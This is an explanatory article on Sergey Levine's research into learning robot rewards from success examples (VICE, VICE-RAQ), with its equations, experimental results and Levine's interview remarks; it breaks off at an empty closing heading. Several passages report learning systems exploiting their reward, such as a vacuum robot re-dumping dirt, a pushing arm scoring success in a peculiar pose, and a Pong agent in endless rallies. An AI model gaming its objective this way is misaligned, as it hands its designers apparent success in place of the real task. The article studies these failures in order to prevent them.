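# Sergey Levine on learning goals without hand-written rewards: VICE and success classifiers

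## Why does Levine want robots to learn goals from examples?

Sergey Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on robots that learn, and a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In 2018 and 2019, he and several co-authors published two methods for telling a robot what to achieve without programming a score for its behaviour. In both, a person supplies examples of the finished task, such as photographs. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes the first method, VICE. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) extends VICE to robots in the real world, with the person also answering a few yes-or-no questions while the robot practises.

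Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves at a task by trial and error. It chooses actions using a policy, a learned rule that maps what it observes to its next action. A reward function scores the states it reaches or the actions it takes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_T, a_T), where r is the reward function, s_t and a_t are the state of the world and the action at step t, and T is the last step of the attempt. In *Sergey Levine*, a July 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levine described learning from reward and punishment as the older, narrower sense of "reinforcement learning" and said people now apply the term to nearly any system that controls something and uses data to improve. The narrower sense matters here because the sum takes r as given, so somebody has to supply it.

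Suppose a robot with a camera has to learn to pour water into a glass up to a certain height. The policy turns each camera image into a movement of the arm. The reward function should return a high score when the glass holds the right amount and a low one when the water is on the table. But the robot receives only a grid of pixel values, so to measure the water's height, somebody must write a program that finds the glass and then the waterline in whatever light the kitchen has. That program is a vision system, and it is fairly hard to build. "End-to-end" learning, in which a single neural network goes from pixels to movements, was attractive because nobody would have to build one. If the reward needs a vision system anyway, Singh and colleagues argue, this "defeats the point of end-to-end learning from pixels".

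Researchers have often got round the difficulty with extra sensors. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras that track fluids, motion-capture systems that track objects and accelerometers that register the state of a door. Each new task needs new equipment, which largely confines the robot to places fitted out for it. The perception system behind the reward also "does not improve or adapt over the robot's lifetime", which is arguably a more serious problem for a machine meant to keep learning. The policy may keep improving for years, but only in ways that the system could already detect when it was installed.

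A hand-written formula takes less work where the robot already measures something relevant, such as the position of its own gripper, but the formula then scores a stand-in for the goal. Fu and colleagues repeat an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for picking up dirt can dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again, indefinitely. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor, but the robot would then have to judge from its own sensors whether the floor is clean, since, as Fu and colleagues point out, it gets no direct signal of this. That is the same problem as with pouring. In the blog post *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, Singh (2019), the first author of the second paper, gives a milder case. A robot that had to drape a cloth over a box earned reward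 for bringing its gripper close to a target position, so it moved the gripper there in a straight line, which cannot drape the cloth.

People still use hand-written rewards because they can work well. *Better Reward Models for Robots*, an article about a newer family of learned reward models, says that a handcrafted function takes a lot of work to write but often guides a robot better than a general-purpose model that judges images and text. The main objections to hand-written rewards are the work they take and that, for tasks such as pouring, nobody knows what to write.

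Inverse reinforcement learning removes the need to write a reward function by hand. A person demonstrates the task step by step, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the recorded demonstrations would score well. The robot can then train on that reward. To record the demonstrations, a person usually has to push the robot's arm through the motions or drive it by remote control, and Singh and colleagues consider both unintuitive and time-consuming. They also object on principle, because reinforcement learning was supposed to let the robot discover for itself how to do things, and a demonstration shows it how.

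A success example is only a state or an image that shows the task completed, with no record of how that happened. For the pouring robot, a photograph of a properly filled glass would do, and the person who takes it can fill the glass by hand. In Fu and colleagues' terms, the expert shows *what* the outcome is and need not show *how* to reach it, or even know how. The robot is also free to find a method that no person would have thought of.

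### The simple success classifier

The obvious way to turn such pictures into a reward predates VICE. Before training begins, a person collects a set of images and labels each one y = 1 for success or y = 0 for failure. A neural network called the success classifier then learns from this set to estimate p(y = 1 | s), the probability that image s shows the task completed. The usual cross-entropy loss adds −log p for each success image and −log(1 − p) for each failure image, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The classifier then stays fixed while the robot trains with log p as its reward.

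The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success, so a state rated at 0.01 earns about −4.6, one rated at 0.5 earns about −0.7, and a certain success earns 0. Singh and colleagues note that these rewards often rise smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which gives it some guidance along the way (researchers call this reward shaping). With a reward only for success, the robot would have to reach the goal by luck.

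Singh's blog post shows how the scheme goes wrong. A robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier of this kind as its only source of reward. By the end, the classifier assigned a success probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker. It made this mistake because the arm had moved into a peculiar position unlike anything among the negative examples.

This happens because training constrains the network's output only on images like those in its training set. On very different images, the output could be almost anything. This hardly matters for a program that sorts holiday photographs, because nobody is looking for the pictures that confuse it. But a reinforcement learning algorithm does in effect search for them, since it moves the policy towards whatever scores well. If the classifier wrongly rejects a few good states, the robot loses some reward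 but may still succeed by another route. But if the classifier wrongly scores a bad state as success and the robot can reach that state, training tends to steer the robot there. This is called classifier exploitation.

With a fixed classifier the only sure protection, according to Singh and colleagues, is a set of negative examples that covers the entire state space. For the pouring robot one would have to photograph the empty glass and the overfull glass, and then the glass on its side, the gripper in front of the lens, the bottle standing behind the glass so that its contents seem to be inside it, and so on without any natural end. Whoever could complete that list would have done at least as much work as the author of a reward formula. (VICE instead takes its negatives from the robot's own attempts.)

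Fu and colleagues compare exploiting a classifier to exploiting a hand-written reward, and the comparison seems right. The vacuum cleaner and the pushing arm both got the full score. Examples of success save a person from programming a reward, but by themselves they do nothing to bring the score closer to what the person wanted.

### Levine's own statements, 2020 to 2026

The papers are joint work, but Levine gave his own view in the 2020 interview, when Fridman asked how one develops good reward functions. Levine answered that reinforcement learning researchers had classically treated the question as a non-issue, assuming that reward simply arrives from outside, and he called this "a little bit of a mistake". He offered two ways of taking the question seriously. One is to look for a general objective from which a machine learns useful skills even when nobody has set it a task. His example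 was a program that tries to minimise surprise and so learns to keep a Tetris board tidy. The other is to think of reward as a means of communication, and ask how a person tells a robot what its objective is.

Success examples fit the second idea, which helps explain what happened in the pushing task. The user wanted the object on the marker, but the goal the robot received was closer to making the image resemble one set of pictures more than another, and it achieved that. On this view, a bad reward is a failure of communication, and the sensible response is to find a better way to communicate the goal or to let the robot ask about it.

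Elsewhere in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Levine warned against assuming that people should tell a machine something just because they know it. His example was gravity, which a robot can learn about from experience because things fall every time it drops them. The argument does not extend to goals, because a robot cannot learn how full its owner likes a glass by watching water fall. A person has to supply some information about the goal, and the remaining question is how little is enough.

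Near the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Levine gives his reason for wanting that amount to be small. He hopes for machines that get better the longer they exist, and complains that present ones "hit a wall somewhere", perhaps because they run in a crude simulator or depend on a labelled data set. He doesn't mention reward functions there, but the complaint fits the objection in the 2019 paper to a perception system that never improves. It applies equally to the simple success classifier, which learns once from a labelled set and then stops.

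Fridman also asked about unintended consequences. Levine said that he was more worried at the time about machines optimising their objectives too poorly than too well. He was thinking of cars and aircraft, where a system that performs badly can kill someone. He expected the opposite problem to arrive "at some point". When Fridman asked whether unintended consequences might appear well before that, Levine agreed that they "can absolutely arise", but said that better optimisation was the bottleneck for safety just then. He thought the risk of existential threats was real, and ranked malicious people first, ahead of systems with fatal flaws and systems that are too capable.

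The pushing arm does not fit this ordering well, because it is a small, harmless case of an objective optimised too well, and it came from Levine's own laboratory a year before the interview. To deal with strategies that a designer fails to foresee, Levine suggested adding an objective that amounts to "don't do weird stuff" by penalising states that are improbable given what the machine has seen before. That would plausibly have kept the arm out of its peculiar position, but it would also make learning harder, since a robot that must discover how to do a task has to try unfamiliar things.

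Six years later his emphasis is much the same. In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, an interview from 2026, he said that if humanoid robots fall short, the most likely reason is reliability. He prefers to use reinforcement learning to get from 95 per cent success to 100, a problem he regards as unsolved. Asked about AI safety, he said he had no very satisfying answer. He expects machines that act in the physical world to raise strictly more concerns than those confined to computers, and he would address them by putting systems into use, watching what goes wrong and adjusting. He did not use the 2020 distinction between optimising too little and too much in that answer.

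Watching and adjusting works well enough when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. Levine made this distinction in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, where he contrasted a child who washes dishes, and may break one, with a teenager driving a car alone. An exploited classifier is a problem for this approach because it scores a failure as a success, and only a person who looks will see the mistake.

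His approach to rewards has changed more. He still treats the goal as something a person has to communicate. He told Patel that one difficulty in learning from deployment is deriving supervision signals so that a system "improves on what you want", and that this may be slightly easier for robots than for chatbots, because a person working alongside a robot has every reason to help and can easily see a badly folded T-shirt. But the method he now talks about most is language. According to Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), his company corrects its robots by speaking to them, and people also write down afterwards what a robot should have "thought" at a given moment, meaning the intermediate text its model produces before it acts. Levine told The Peterman Post that he was once sceptical that language would be useful and shared the common belief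 that robots should learn from scratch, but he now thinks they need broad prior knowledge.

He has also become friendlier to demonstrations. The paper he recommended in that interview showed that people could easily record very dexterous tasks by remote control, using hobbyist arms that cost about $7,000. This weakens the 2019 complaint that demonstrations burden the user, but it does not address the objection in principle that a demonstration shows the robot what it was meant to discover.

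Levine recently told Automated about a robot that was washing plates and putting them in a drying rack. It dropped a clean plate on the floor, picked it up and put it away. He described this as a failure of common sense. The mistake would also get past a success classifier that checks only the final image, because the rack would look the same as if the robot had done the task properly.

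## How does VICE turn examples of success into a reward?

VICE retrains the success classifier throughout learning, using states from the robot's own attempts as negative examples. A person describes the task as an event, such as the object resting on the marker, and training makes that event more probable. Fu and colleagues write the event as a variable e_t, which equals 1 if the event happens at step t and 0 if it does not. The reward is the logarithm of the event's probability given the state and action, log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t).

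The logarithm connects this to ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the event should happen at every step. If its chances at different steps are independent given the states and actions, the probability that it happens at every step is the product of the probabilities at each step. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the log probabilities, which reinforcement learning can maximise as a sum of rewards.

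### Choosing actions by inference

The link between rewards and probabilities is older than VICE. Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces it through work by Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen, Marc Toussaint and Brian Ziebart. The tutorial starts with an ordinary reward r and defines the probability of an event as exp(r(s, a)). A probability cannot exceed 1, so r must be zero or negative, but this is not a real restriction because one can subtract the largest possible reward from every reward. VICE instead starts with the probability and derives the reward from it. Levine had hoped for something like this, calling reward design "as much art as science" and suggesting that reading rewards as log probabilities might make them easier to specify.

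Choosing actions then becomes a problem of inference: assume that the event happened at every step, and ask which actions probably led to it. In a world without chance, each feasible sequence of actions gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A sequence with a total of −1 is about 7.4 times as probable as one with a total of −3, and the ideal policy produces both in that proportion. Training towards this ideal means maximising the expected sum, over all steps, of

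log p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The second term is larger for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so it rewards variety. Its average is the policy's entropy, and researchers call this approach maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Levine gives the example of a four-legged robot whose reward depends only on its speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a robot that runs in one arbitrary direction, whereas the maximum entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability.

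When outcomes depend on chance, exact inference can favour risky actions, a tendency Levine calls risk-seeking. Suppose a gamble leads with equal probability to a total reward of 0 or −10, while a safe action always leads to −1. Exact inference averages exp(reward) over the outcomes, which gives 0.50 for the gamble and 0.37 for the safe action, so it favours the gamble. Levine's correction is a form of variational inference (hence the first word of VICE's name) that lets the policy change but holds the behaviour of the world fixed. The calculation then averages the rewards themselves, which gives −5 for the gamble and −1 for the safe action, so it favours the safe action. This procedure maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the event, so VICE only approximately maximises the probability of success.

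O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that this kind of inference ignores what the agent does not yet know. In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. One always gives a reward of 1, another always gives either 2 or −2 (the agent doesn't know which), and the rest give slightly less than 1. Trying the unknown action once would reveal its reward, which is at most 3 less than the first action would give. But if 2 and −2 are equally likely, its expected reward is 0, and a policy that weights actions by the exponential of their expected reward will seldom try it. With 100 actions, it would do so about once in 270 attempts. They grant that such algorithms perform well where exploration is not the main difficulty, and they show that a small modification fixes the problem. The criticism plausibly applies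 to VICE too, since the entropy term makes a robot vary its actions without directing it towards the ones it knows least about.

### When should the event happen?

The person also has to choose an inference query, which specifies when the event should happen. ALL means the event should happen at every step, which suits a robot that has to keep its balance. AT means it should happen at one set step, and ANY means it should happen at least once.

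Write p_t for p(e_t = 1 | s_t, a_t), and Q_t for the log probability that the rest of an attempt, from step t onwards, satisfies the query. For a given sequence of states and actions, one can compute Q_t backwards from the last step, where it equals log p_T under both ALL and ANY:

- ALL: Q_t = log p_t + Q_{t+1}
- ANY: Q_t = log[p_t + (1 − p_t) · exp(Q_{t+1})]

Under ALL, the event must happen now and at every later step, so the log probabilities add up. Under ANY, the event can happen now or, if it does not, at a later step. Under AT, only the log probability at the chosen step counts.

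For example, two attempts might have three steps each, with event probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 in attempt A and 0.5 at every step in attempt B. Under ALL, A has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and B has 0.125, so B is better. Under ANY, the calculation for A starts from the last step, which has a probability of 0.1. Adding the second step raises this to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and adding the first raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.919. B reaches only 0.875, so A is better. A therefore suits a robot that should reach a place once, while B suits one that should stay near it.

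ANY closely resembles a common setup in which the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the attempt ends there. Fu and colleagues point out that ANY does not require anyone to observe the event, so it also works when the robot is unsure whether it has succeeded. However, because of how the formula combines probabilities, small errors can add up to near-certain "success" over a long attempt. A robot that spends 100 steps in states with an event probability of 0.05 gets a total of 0.994, more than a robot that reaches one state rated 0.9 and scores zero everywhere else.

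To compare the queries, Fu and colleagues first wrote the event probabilities by hand, as functions that fall with distance from a target. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joints, had to reach a position, and Lobber, a simulated arm, had to throw a block to a goal. Over five trials, the average distance from the target was nearly the same under both queries, but the minimum distance was smaller under ANY, at 0.97 against 2.01 for ALL on HalfCheetah and 0.25 against 0.36 on Lobber. Fu and colleagues report on the project page that under ANY the arm tends to throw the block through the goal, while under ALL it makes a short toss that keeps the block nearby throughout.

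The descriptions of the throws are better evidence than the distances. The minimum distance reported for HalfCheetah, 2.01, is larger than the average distance for the same policies, 1.33. This is impossible unless the two figures measure different things, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. On Lobber, the two minimums differ by 0.11, which is small because each has a spread of about 0.2 across the trials.

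### Learning the event from examples

For most tasks nobody can write the event probabilities by hand, so VICE learns them from examples of success. Inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to the ALL query. It assumes that the expert makes the event happen at every step, so it needs the whole demonstration. Under the AT and ANY queries the event has to happen only once, so a collection of states in which it happened can be enough.

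Learning runs in a loop. The robot carries out its current policy and records the states it reaches and the actions it takes. The algorithm then trains a classifier, known as the discriminator, to tell the success examples from these recordings. It updates the policy with the reward derived from the discriminator, and the robot tries again. VICE takes the form of its discriminator from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who had used it to learn from full demonstrations:

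D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [p(s, a) + π(a | s)]

Here D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the success examples. A neural network learns p, which stands for the event probability, while π needs no learning because the algorithm can compute it from the policy. Since 1 − D equals π / (p + π), dividing D by 1 − D leaves p / π, and so

log D − log(1 − D) = log p − log π

The right-hand side is the quantity that maximum entropy reinforcement learning already maximises at each step. This answers most of an objection from a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Fu and colleagues. The reviewer saw a "big gap" between the theorems, in which the reward is log p, and the algorithm, which uses log D − log(1 − D). The two rewards differ by the entropy term. The reviewer raised the score after reading the reply.

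Suppose the pushing arm finds a pose that the discriminator wrongly rates as success. The policy seldom moves into it at first, so let π be 0.1 and p be 0.9. D is then 0.9, and the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. Training steers the arm towards the pose, and by the time π reaches 0.5, the reward has fallen to log 1.8, about 0.6, though p has not changed. Suppose the discriminator then trains again, on data where the pose appears in 100 of 1,000 recordings from the policy and something like it appears in only 1 of 1,000 success examples. The best possible discriminator now outputs 1/101, or about 0.01, which makes the reward log(1/100), about −4.6. Since π is still 0.5, p has to fall to 0.005. The arm's visits to the pose have removed the reward for it, without anyone having to anticipate the pose.

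Including π in the formula also means the reward can remain useful once the policy's behaviour is indistinguishable from the examples. At that point, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine note that an ordinary discriminator is then useless as a reward, because it gives every state the same score. In their version, D = 0.5 means that p equals π, so the network that represents p can still give different values to different actions.

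The formula also has drawbacks. Because it contains π(a | s), each success example in the 2018 version must include an action, so a photograph alone is not enough. (The 2019 version fills in the missing action from the current policy.) The VICE paper also acknowledges in an appendix that the discriminator rests on an approximation. One source of inexactness is visible in the formula, where π(a | s) covers only the policy's choice of action. How often a state and action appear in the recordings also depends on how often the policy reaches that state. The learned p has to compensate for this, so it is not strictly the probability that the event happened. In the pose example, the 0.005 came from counting how often the pose appeared, without checking where the object was. The inexactness probably matters more for ANY than for ALL, because the ANY formula also uses 1 − p.

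### The simulated tasks

Fu and colleagues tested the full method on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point had to reach a goal in a maze seen from above in 64-by-64-pixel images, and the algorithm received 1,000 success examples. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a place three metres away, with 500 examples. In Pusher, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal using camera images and joint readings, with 10,000 examples.

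They compared VICE with a fixed classifier, trained beforehand to distinguish the success examples from states that a random policy had reached. A third robot received the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, so lower is better. It lists one figure per task for the true signal.

| Task | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
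|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | |

VICE did better than the fixed classifier on all three tasks. On Ant, the fixed classifier with the ANY query left the robot 3.93 from the goal on average, apparently farther than where it started. The Pusher result is the clearest, because the spread across trials was only about 0.01 for both methods. On Maze, the spread was nearly as large as the distances, so the advantage there is uncertain. VICE performed about the same with the ALL and ANY queries on every task.

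More surprisingly, VICE also beat the true success signal on Ant and Pusher. Fu and colleagues attribute this to reward shaping, since the learned probability can rise as the robot gets nearer to the goal, while the true signal stays at 0 until the robot happens to enter the goal region. On Pusher, VICE performed about as well as a reward they had shaped by hand from the distances between arm, block and goal. The Maze result fits this explanation if a point wandering through a small maze finds the goal often enough by chance for the true signal to work without shaping.

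The explanation is plausible, but the two methods had different information. Fu and colleagues stress that VICE had weaker supervision, since it received no signal of whether any attempt had succeeded. But it also had hundreds or thousands of examples of what the goal looks like, while the robot with the true signal had to discover the goal on its own. According to the project page, the arm does eventually learn to push the block to the target using the true signal, but much less efficiently. VICE's advantage on Pusher therefore seems to be that it learns faster.

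A stricter kind of shaping has a guarantee that VICE lacks. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes which policy is best. Here s′ is the next state, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The slope of a learned classifier need not take this form, so it could in principle lead the robot somewhere other than the goal. Fu and colleagues add in their 2017 paper that even a reward shaped in Ng's way can fail once the dynamics of the environment change. The VICE experiments trained and tested each policy in the same environment, so they don't show whether VICE's rewards would still work after such a change.

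The classifier's reward does not automatically rise gradually toward the goal. Singh and colleagues later observed that a neural network's output can jump sharply after a small change in the image, and a reward that jumps is hardly more helpful than one given only at the goal. They smoothed the classifier with mixup, which trains it on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70 per cent success image and 30 per cent failure image gets the label 0.7.

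### When the robot really succeeds

Training may be unstable because the discriminator and the policy keep changing in response to each other. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, lists this as a drawback of all such adversarial methods. The 2018 algorithm seems particularly prone to it, since it takes its negatives from the policy's latest attempts. Once the arm stops adopting the peculiar pose, the recordings that corrected the discriminator drop out of the training data, and the pose could score highly again. The version in the slides keeps adding visited states to its set of negatives, which should help. The slides also recommend regularisation techniques from research on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training against a classifier in a similar way.

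A second objection is that VICE labels everything the policy does as negative, including its successes. This is harmless early in training, when there are hardly any successes, but as the robot improves, more of the examples labeled negative show the task completed. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the policy is perfect and the discriminator can lower its error only by using irrelevant peculiarities of the expert's examples. A successful attempt may then receive as little reward as a failed one.

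According to the Stanford slides, however, the classifier will output at least 0.5 for a successful state if each training batch contains as many success examples as policy states. This holds for successes taken together, because all of the examples are successes and at most all of the policy's states are, but it may not hold for each kind of success. Suppose the examples show the object in ten acceptable positions equally often, and the policy puts it in one of them in 60 per cent of its recorded states. That position accounts for 10 per cent of the examples, so the best classifier gives it 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.14. Training then pushes the robot to vary where it puts the object, even though the user would accept any of the ten positions.

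Other researchers have changed what counts as a negative. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) treats the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Such methods subtract the hidden successes' expected contribution from the penalty, which usually requires estimating how common those successes are. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) proposes a simpler rule for a system that learns to follow instructions. It ranks the policy's states by the reward model's score and excludes a chosen top percentage from the negatives, because those states are the most likely to be real successes.

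For VICE, discarding the highest-scoring states under that rule could remove the negatives that made the arm give up its peculiar pose, because classifier exploitation also occurs in those states. The algorithm cannot determine from a high score whether the robot has found a new way to succeed or a new way to exploit the classifier.

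## What do a few human answers add, and how well did real robots learn?

A person looking at the scene can usually tell whether the robot has completed the task or only exploited the classifier. So in the 2019 method, the robot occasionally shows a person an image and asks whether the task is complete. VICE also needed other changes before it could run on a real robot.

The largest obstacle was the amount of practice. For Ant and Pusher, Fu and colleagues trained for 10 million steps per run, in 1,000 rounds of 10,000. The real arm in the 2019 experiments took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per step, so the same amount of practice would have taken roughly 65 to 100 days of continuous operation. VICE also needed many success examples. Singh and colleagues give the number as several thousand in one passage and about 50,000 for images in another, while the largest set in the 2018 paper had 10,000. Each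 example also had to include an action, which a photograph does not show.

### Learning from stored experience

VICE needed so much practice largely because its learning algorithm was on-policy, meaning that it learned only from what the current policy had just done. After each update, the algorithm discarded its recordings, because they came from the old policy, and collected new ones. An off-policy algorithm stores its recordings in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends off-policy methods where data are hard to collect, as in robotics.

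Singh and colleagues switched to the off-policy algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, another paper with Levine as a co-author. Soft actor-critic trains the policy (the actor) alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for varied behaviour. Each entry in the buffer records a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Training moves the critic's estimate for that entry towards

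r(s) + γ [Q(s′, a′) − log π(a′ | s′)]

where γ is the discount factor and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. Old entries stay useful because the algorithm chooses a′ afresh each time. If a certain push once moved the mug two centimetres to the left, that remains true however much the policy has changed since.

An ordinary replay buffer also stores the reward for each entry. Singh and colleagues instead compute it from the current classifier whenever the algorithm draws an entry, so the reward stays up to date as the classifier changes. Once the classifier stops rating the pushing arm's peculiar pose as success, every stored visit to that pose loses its reward, and the arm does not have to return to it.

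The buffer also supplies the negative examples, so evidence against an old exploit stays in the training data, whereas the 2018 version could lose it. Strictly, the discriminator's formula assumes that negatives come from the current policy. Importance weights would correct for the difference by counting each old recording more or less heavily depending on how likely the current policy would be to produce it. Singh and colleagues omit the weights, citing earlier work that did so in both theory and practice.

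To get actions for the success images, the algorithm feeds each image to the current policy and samples an action. Singh and colleagues argue that the policy eventually acts as the expert would, so training reaches the same result as it would with real actions. This argument doesn't cover early training, when the policy is close to random and the sampled actions carry little information. The harm is probably limited, because in this version the learned part of the discriminator, which provides the reward, depends only on the image.

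The last change was mixup, which trains the classifier on blended images to keep its output from changing abruptly. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues developed it for ordinary classification in *mixup* (2017) and found that it made networks less sensitive to small changes in inputs that lie between training examples. Singh and colleagues drew the proportions of each blend at random, with every proportion equally likely. In simulation, this helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly hurt performance at pushing a mug. This may be partly because a blend doesn't show a half-finished task. Mixing an image of a mug at the edge of the table with one of a mug on the coaster gives two faint mugs, so the score may not rise steadily as a single solid mug moves between those places.

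### Which image should the person label?

Singh and colleagues first added human answers to the simple success classifier, without VICE. They call this reinforcement learning with active queries, or RAQ. At fixed intervals, a person labels one state from the robot's recent experience as success or failure. The labelled state joins the training set, and the classifier trains a little more. Labelling every state would make the reward very accurate, but a run on a real robot visits thousands or tens of thousands of states.

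The rule that worked best for choosing what to label was to pick the state with the highest estimated probability of success among those visited since the last query. Another common rule is to pick the example about which the classifier is least certain, with a probability near 0.5, but this gave poor results. The 2019 paper and Singh's thesis, *Real World Robot Learning* (2021), both report these results, although the paper's introduction and the thesis also describe the queries as based on uncertainty.

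Suppose the classifier has rated three recent states at 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. The uncertainty rule would pick the middle one. If that state is a failure, the mistake is fairly harmless, since the reward only moderately encourages the robot to return to it. But if the state rated 0.97 is a failure, it earns almost the maximum reward, and training is already steering the robot towards it. Only highly rated states can be harmful false positives, so those are the ones worth checking. Uncertain states are also likely to be failures, and the robot already produces plenty of those.

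Christiano, Leike and colleagues found something similar when they used uncertainty to choose questions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and selected the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. The timing of the answers also mattered. When the reward model was trained only on early answers, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

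Picking the highest-rated state has its own drawback. If the robot succeeds in a way that resembles none of the examples, the classifier may rate that state at only 0.03, and the person will never see it.

### One round of VICE-RAQ

RAQ uses little of the robot's experience. In the real-world experiments, the person labelled between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of the states, and the classifier learned nothing from the rest. VICE learns from all of the states, but its set of success examples never grows. VICE-RAQ combines the two methods.

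For the mug-pushing task, a person first supplies 80 images of the mug on its coaster. The arm then pushes the mug around using its current policy, and the results are stored in a buffer. The algorithm trains the discriminator to tell the 80 images, paired with sampled actions, from entries in the buffer. It then draws more entries, scores them with the updated discriminator, and trains the critic and the policy on the result. Every 250 steps, it also asks the person whether the highest-rated image since the last query shows success. If the answer is yes, the algorithm adds the image to the original 80. If the answer is no, it adds nothing, because the image is already in the buffer, where everything counts as a failure.

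So in VICE-RAQ a "no" has no effect on training. The answers help only by adding successes, and the argument about catching false positives applies to RAQ on its own. Asking about the highest-rated state still makes sense in VICE-RAQ because that state is the most likely to be a success worth adding.

A confirmed success also stays in the buffer, where it counts as a failure, but this does little harm at first. If the algorithm draws equally from 100 success images and 10,000 buffer entries, the image turns up 100 times as often among the successes. An ordinary classifier would then ideally rate it at about 0.99, provided nothing else in the buffer looks like it. As the robot improves, similar images accumulate in the buffer and lower the rating, while each further "yes" raises it.

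### Results in simulation

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or lift a tennis ball to a point 20 centimetres above the table. The policy received only small camera images, and each task came with 10 success images. They trained every method five times from different random starting points.

On the door task, VICE-RAQ reached a success rate of nearly 100 per cent across the five runs. VICE and RAQ succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while training with the fixed classifier or the true success signal failed almost every time. VICE-RAQ also did much better than the other methods on the ball task. VICE solved the mug task in all five runs without queries.

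The number of queries varied a lot between tasks. The robot made one query every 25,000 steps for the mug, every 10,000 for the door and every 1,000 for the ball. According to the learning curves in Singh's thesis, training lasted about 500,000, 300,000 and 800,000 steps respectively, so the robot made about 20, 30 and 800 queries if it kept querying throughout. A simulator can answer 800 queries automatically because it has the ball's position, but if a person had to answer them, 800 would be more than a few.

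### Results on a real arm

The real-world tests used a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints, and gave the policy only the camera image. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 success images for each task. Only VICE-RAQ and RAQ used the queries listed in the table, and the success rates come from 10 trials of each trained policy.

| Task | Practice | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
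|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 steps, about 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 steps, about 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 19,000 steps, about 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed on every task, so learning efficiently from stored experience was not enough without a better reward. On draping, adding 50 human answers to VICE made no measurable difference. The evidence for combining the methods comes from the other two tasks, where VICE-RAQ succeeded every time and neither VICE nor RAQ alone did.

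It is less clear why RAQ did better on the mug and VICE on the book. VICE's score of zero on the mug is particularly odd, because in simulation it solved a very similar task in all five runs with an eighth as many success images. But those runs were up to 80 times as long. Perhaps VICE could have learned the real task with more practice, and the queries mainly sped up learning.

The bookshelf had more than one empty slot, and the success images showed books in both acceptable positions. The robot usually put the book in whichever slot was nearer to its starting point. Matching a single goal image would have required it to use the same slot every time. A classifier can represent a condition that several scenes satisfy, such as "the book is in an empty slot." The random starting positions probably helped too. They led the robot to use both slots, so neither slot added as many negatives to the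 buffer as a single favourite position would have.

For draping, Singh and colleagues also tested a policy with the hand-written distance reward, and it satisfied the reward without draping the cloth. This comparison between rewards is not quite fair, though, because the policy received only the gripper's position, not images of the cloth. Testing the same distance reward on a policy with a camera would have been fairer.

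### How much do the results prove?

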